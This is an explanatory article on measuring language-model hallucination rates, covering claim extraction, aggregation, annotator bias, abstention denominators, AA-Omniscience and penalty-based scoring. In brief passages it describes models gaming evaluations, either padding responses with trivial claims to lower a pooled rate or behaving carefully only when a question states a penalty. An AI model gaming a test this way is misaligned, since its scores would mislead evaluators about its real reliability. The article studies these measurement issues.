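*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gave an early answer, proposing that a good claim should make sense by itself and contain as little added information as possible. Added information can cause an evaluator to count one error twice. If a response wrongly dates Google's founding to 2001 and then correctly says that it went public in 2004, an extractor could write "Google, founded in 2001, went public in 2004". The evaluator would then count the wrong founding date as an error in this claim as well as in the claim about the founding. "Google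 went public in 2004" makes sense without the founding date.

Metropolitansky and Larson built a program called Claimify, which uses a language model to process a response one sentence at a time.

1. It drops opinions and anything else that nobody could verify.
2. It looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text describes one company as a maker of solar panels and the other as a water-saver for farms, Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly. If the text doesn't settle the matter, Claimify discards the whole sentence.
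3. It splits what remains into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

Discarding unclear sentences prevents bad guesses about their meaning, but it also excludes them from the hallucination rate, even when parts of them are clear and false. A model that writes vaguely could therefore get a lower rate than one that makes specific claims.

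### How well the extractors did

The researchers compared Claimify with three other extractors on 396 chatbot answers, using GPT-4o throughout. The table shows the number of claims in one of the tests, the share of claims that the answers entailed, and the share of the answers' checkable information that the claims captured. The last column shows the share of claims whose verdict changed when the researchers restored the missing context.

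| Extractor | Claims | Entailed by the response | Checkable information captured | Verdict changed by context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 13.0% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 12.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 11.9% |

If the lists from VeriScore and DnD each contained 100 false claims, the hallucination rates would be 1.3% for VeriScore and 0.4% for DnD. About 11% of DnD's claims did not follow from the response, so an evaluator could count errors against the model that were not in its response. VeriScore rarely extracted such claims, but it missed 44% of the checkable information, along with any errors in it.

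The last column concerns claims whose verdict can change when context is added. In one of the paper's examples, a response describes a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark it false. To find such cases, GPT-4o rewrote each claim with as much context as possible, and a search program looked for evidence for the original and the longer version separately. With Google Search, the program found support for only the original version of 6.5% of Claimify's claims, and for only the longer version of 5.0%.

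Some of the 6.5% may not be extraction errors, because evidence for a detailed claim is harder to find. Few web pages, for example, report what a guest said in one podcast episode. Still, with all four extractors, the verdict changed for roughly one claim in eight or nine, which is a lot if the evaluator wants to measure a hallucination rate of a few percent.

In another 7.9% of cases, both versions of Claimify's claim had support, but the evidence for the short version did not support the long one. For example, a response might call Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extractor might write "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a different Miller, who designs buildings, would support that claim. The label "supported" would then be correct only by luck, but the hallucination rate would count it like any other correct label.

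### From claims to whole responses

Many readers want to know how often a response contains any hallucination. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being false, the chance that a response with 20 claims contains at least one false claim is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

So a model with a 2% rate per claim has a 33% rate per response. With 50 claims per response, the figure is 64%.

Converting between the rate per claim and the rate per response requires knowing how the errors are spread, and real errors tend to cluster. In 100 responses of 20 claims each, a 2% rate per claim means 40 false claims. The rate per response would be 2% if two responses contained all of them, but 40% if they were in 40 different responses.

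The hallucination rate also depends on how the labels are combined. Suppose one response has 4 false claims out of 40 and another has 1 out of 2. Pooling the claims gives a rate of 12% (5 of 42), averaging the two responses' rates gives 30%, and counting the responses that contain an error gives 100%. Pooling gives long responses more weight, and a model can lower its pooled rate by adding safe, trivial statements.

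Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the strict rule in a benchmark of legal work. A task scores zero if the finished document contains one "material" hallucination, even if it passes every other criterion. This makes sense for a legal brief, where one invented case can do serious damage. Harmless slips don't count as material, so someone must also judge how severe each hallucination is.

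### Annotators who average

Many summarization benchmarks have only one human label per summary. Researchers usually assume that the annotators called a summary faithful only if every sentence was faithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested this assumption on four benchmarks.

These benchmarks have no human labels for single sentences, so five openly available models labeled each sentence as 1 (faithful) or 0 (unfaithful). The researchers then combined each summary's sentence labels by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum is 0 if any sentence is unfaithful, which matches the strict rule, and the mean is the share of faithful sentences. A summary with three sentences, one of them unfaithful, has a minimum of 0 and a mean of 0.67. If annotators follow the strict rule, their labels for whole summaries should correlate better with the minimum than with the mean.

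The table gives the correlations for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns come from a manual review of summaries that humans had called faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. An annotator reread the flagged sentences.

| Benchmark | Sentences per summary | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
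|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean matched the human labels better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, it did so for only three of the five, and most of the differences were smaller than the margin of error on each correlation.

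Error-prone judges could produce the same pattern, because one false alarm lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. To address this, the researchers prove that a mean that does at least as well as the minimum is evidence of averaging, as long as the judges' error rate per sentence stays below a threshold. An annotator labelled 492 sentences without seeing the judges' decisions, and measured against those labels, every judge was below the threshold. Qwen3-32B was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, and Llama-3.1-8B on up to 29%. However, the proof assumes that judges miss errors as often as they raise false alarms, which was often untrue of the judges that Valjakka and colleagues tested.

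The manual review is more direct evidence. A single annotator confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences as errors, so humans had approved some summaries that contained false sentences. The annotator looked only at sentences that the judges had flagged, which may have encouraged agreement with the judges.

The summaries labeled faithful in HaluEval are reference summaries from a news dataset, and many of the confirmed errors in them were stray pieces of website text. The labels may come from an annotator who averages, but it may also be that nobody checked the references sentence by sentence. That second possibility weakens what looks like the clearest of the four results.

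Zhang and colleagues suggest that annotators form an overall impression because checking every sentence is tiring. If so, the effect should be strongest for long summaries, but it was weak on DiverSumm, which has the longest, and strong on AggreFact-Other, where summaries average two sentences. The researchers also simulated the two benchmarks where the effect was weak. On AggreFact-CNN, the mean would lead by only 0.03 even if annotators averaged on 60% of the summaries. The method therefore can't detect much there, so the weak result is not good evidence that those labels are unbiased.

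If annotators average over a summary's sentences instead of rejecting it for a single false one, the measured share of summaries with a hallucination will be too low. A detector that correctly rejects such a summary will also be scored as wrong because it disagrees with the human label. Evaluators can avoid both problems by collecting a label for each sentence and using software to mark a summary as hallucinated if any sentence is false.

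### Dividing by different totals

For short questions, the unit is simple, and most of the confusion comes from abstentions. In the following example, two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 15% | 20% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 16% | 29% |
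| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 40% |

Model A looks better by the first two rates and much worse by the last. A company estimating how many false answers its customers will get needs the number of false answers as a share of all questions. A customer deciding whether to believe an answer needs it as a share of attempted questions. The number of false answers as a share of questions not answered correctly measures how often a model answers falsely instead of abstaining when it lacks the right answer, which is mainly useful to developers teaching it to abstain.

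The choice of denominator can also change how far apart two models seem. HalluLens divides the number of hallucinated answers by the number of questions attempted, which gave GPT-4o a rate of 45% and Llama-3.1-405B a rate of 27%. Dividing instead by all questions not answered correctly, including abstentions, gives about 91% and 17%. The gap widens because Llama abstained far more often.

Publishing the numbers of right, wrong and abstained answers would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

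### AA-Omniscience

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, which uses the last of the three denominators. Models answer short, difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, without documents or web search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model assigns one of four labels. For a question about the energy content of coke made from coal, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. The two main measures are:

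hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The current version has 3,000 questions, down from the original 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, corrected others and changed the grading model, so scores from the current and original versions are not directly comparable.

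According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67). The difference means it answers about 12% of all questions wrong. Since it fails to answer 21% correctly, its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%, although rounding could put it anywhere from 51% to 63%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each, and LFM3-1.7B is third, at 8%. This tiny model probably ranks so high because it often abstains, and a model that always abstained would have a rate of 0%.

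Each model's rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the set of questions differs between models. For Fable 5.2, that set is a fifth of the test, presumably the hardest part for it, while for a tiny model it is likely to be most of the test. A model's rate can therefore rise when the model improves. If Model A learned the answers to four of the five questions it abstained on, it would have 84 right answers, 15 wrong answers and 1 abstention. Its rate would rise from 75% to 94% although it made no new errors.

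Net score and hallucination rate can also rise together because a model guesses more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 gained 7 points over its predecessor on the test, while its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. It answered more often when uncertain, and evidently enough of those answers were right to offset the wrong ones.

The net score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in 2025. The most cautious real model still attempted 42% of the questions.

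A hallucination rate published under one model's name can include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Claude Fable 5 passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. The published rate therefore describes the two models together, which is what a customer would get, but a researcher studying Fable 5 alone would need to exclude those questions.

Writers often report a hallucination rate without its denominator. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) writes that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". The article also reports that the model answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so the rate applies only to the remaining questions, which are at most 55% of the total, and at most 2.3% of all its responses are wrong. Here the mistake makes the model look worse than it is.

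The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These can't be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly, so the model gave incorrect answers to about 40% of all questions.

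### Stating the penalty in the question

Under Kalai and colleagues' proposal, mentioned earlier, each question would state the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. A model that is 70% sure loses 0.2 points. The break-even point is 75%. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but their own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to about 67%.)

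Earlier versions of the American SAT exam also penalized wrong answers. Under the proposal, the test would tell the model the penalty, which most earlier hallucination tests don't do. If the penalty is secret, the scores partly measure whether a model's tendency to guess or abstain happens to suit the scoring rule. The researchers also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. They argue that a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many popular tests that reward guessing.

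An evaluator could also ask the same questions under several penalties for wrong answers and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. A model that does so at the right points has what the paper calls behavioral calibration. This test doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, Model A from the earlier example scores 80 − 45 = 35 and Model B scores 50 − 60 = −10. Model A scores higher at any penalty because it has more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so the proposal ranks the two models in the opposite order from AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate. But if the penalty exceeds about 5.3 points, Model A's score is negative, and it would do better to abstain on every question unless it can identify its weakest answers and abstain only on those.

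Models may not follow the rule. The AA-Omniscience prompt already states that abstaining is better than answering wrongly, yet Jackson and colleagues found a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for their first author's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. Neither prompt gave a numerical penalty, so these results don't refute the proposal, but they suggest that an instruction is not enough without training. Training can apparently make models abstain much more often. Kalai and colleagues report that o4-mini abstained on 1% of SimpleQA questions and the later gpt-5-thinking-mini on 52%.

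The score also depends on how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model with 90% confidence in answers that are right only 60% of the time will lose an average of 0.6 points per question even if it follows the rule. The low score would be deserved, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was overconfidence or a failure to account for the penalty.

The scheme works poorly for long answers. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating any response that contains a falsehood as an error. Under that rule, a response with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has only a 67% chance of containing no errors. With a penalty of 3, the model should refuse to write it, though most users would be glad to have it. They recognise that degrees of hallucination would be more natural here. A separate penalty for each false claim would work better than a single penalty for the whole response.

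The size of the penalty is also hard to set. Ideally it would reflect the harm a wrong answer could do, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. They accept somewhat arbitrary penalties as long as the question states them. This is reasonable for comparing models, but ordinary users don't attach penalties to their questions. A model could learn to be careful when a question states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise, and the test would not detect this.

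The scheme also does not account for what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Asking for clarification would score zero, the same as "I don't know", even when it is the most helpful response.

On balance, the proposal seems an improvement for short questions with one clear answer. It states the penalty for errors instead of leaving it implicit, so people who disagree with that penalty can recalculate the score with their own. But the model produced its answers under the original penalty, so a full comparison requires running the test again.

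### The same model on different tests

One model's rates can vary widely, as GPT-5.5's do. The AA-Omniscience figure is for the original set of questions and comes from a blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026). The other figures come from HalluWorld and from Ahmed and colleagues' study of outdated documents.

| Test | Rate | Reference | View | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
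| AA-Omniscience | 86% | Answers taken from authoritative publications | The question only | Questions not answered correctly |
| HalluWorld, chess | 0.3% | A chess engine's results | The whole board | All questions |
| HalluWorld, terminal | 5.9% | Answers written from a recorded session | A long log of the session | All questions |
| Outdated medical documents | 89% | Current medical guidance | The question and one outdated document | Questions answered correctly without the document |

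Every row uses the same unit, one answer to one question, so the unit can't explain the differences. The denominator explains part of them. If GPT-5.5 had answered half of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, its 86% rate would be 43% of all questions, still far above the HalluWorld rates.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the view. In chess, the board contains everything needed for the answer, and the model has time to work it out. In AA-Omniscience, the model has to recall an obscure fact, and thinking for longer can't supply one it hasn't learned. The makers also tried the questions on leading models to keep the test difficult. The 89% is high because the view contained a document that contradicted correct answers GPT-5.5 had already learned.

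The blog's headline comparison, that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as much as the open model GLM-5.2, is based on rates of 86% and 28%. The post explains the denominator correctly further down, but a rate three times as high doesn't mean three times as many false answers, because a model that knows more has fewer questions left to get wrong. Model A, for example, gives fewer false answers than Model B even though its rate is nearly twice as high.

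Similar rates can be just as misleading. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% on AA-Omniscience with a high reasoning setting and averaged 71.8% on HalluHard without extended thinking, but the two figures are close by coincidence. HalluHard mostly counts cited claims, so a true statement with a poor citation raises its rate, even though AA-Omniscience would count the statement as correct.

For newer models, the gap between a developer's rate and an outside one can be even larger. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's launch announcement put Astra's rate at 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that OpenAI changed this to 2% within hours, and changed Sol's figure from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had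 made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate of the available model's performance.

The 51% and the 2% could both be correct. AA-Omniscience leaves every question that Astra answered correctly out of the denominator, and its questions are deliberately hard. Without the same details for OpenAI's rate, a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the denominator and how much from the questions.

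Artificial Analysis and OpenAI both found that Astra hallucinates less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is some evidence of a real improvement. Its size is much less certain, because Astra's rate was a little over half of Sol's according to Artificial Analysis, about a third in OpenAI's first version and about a fifth in its second.
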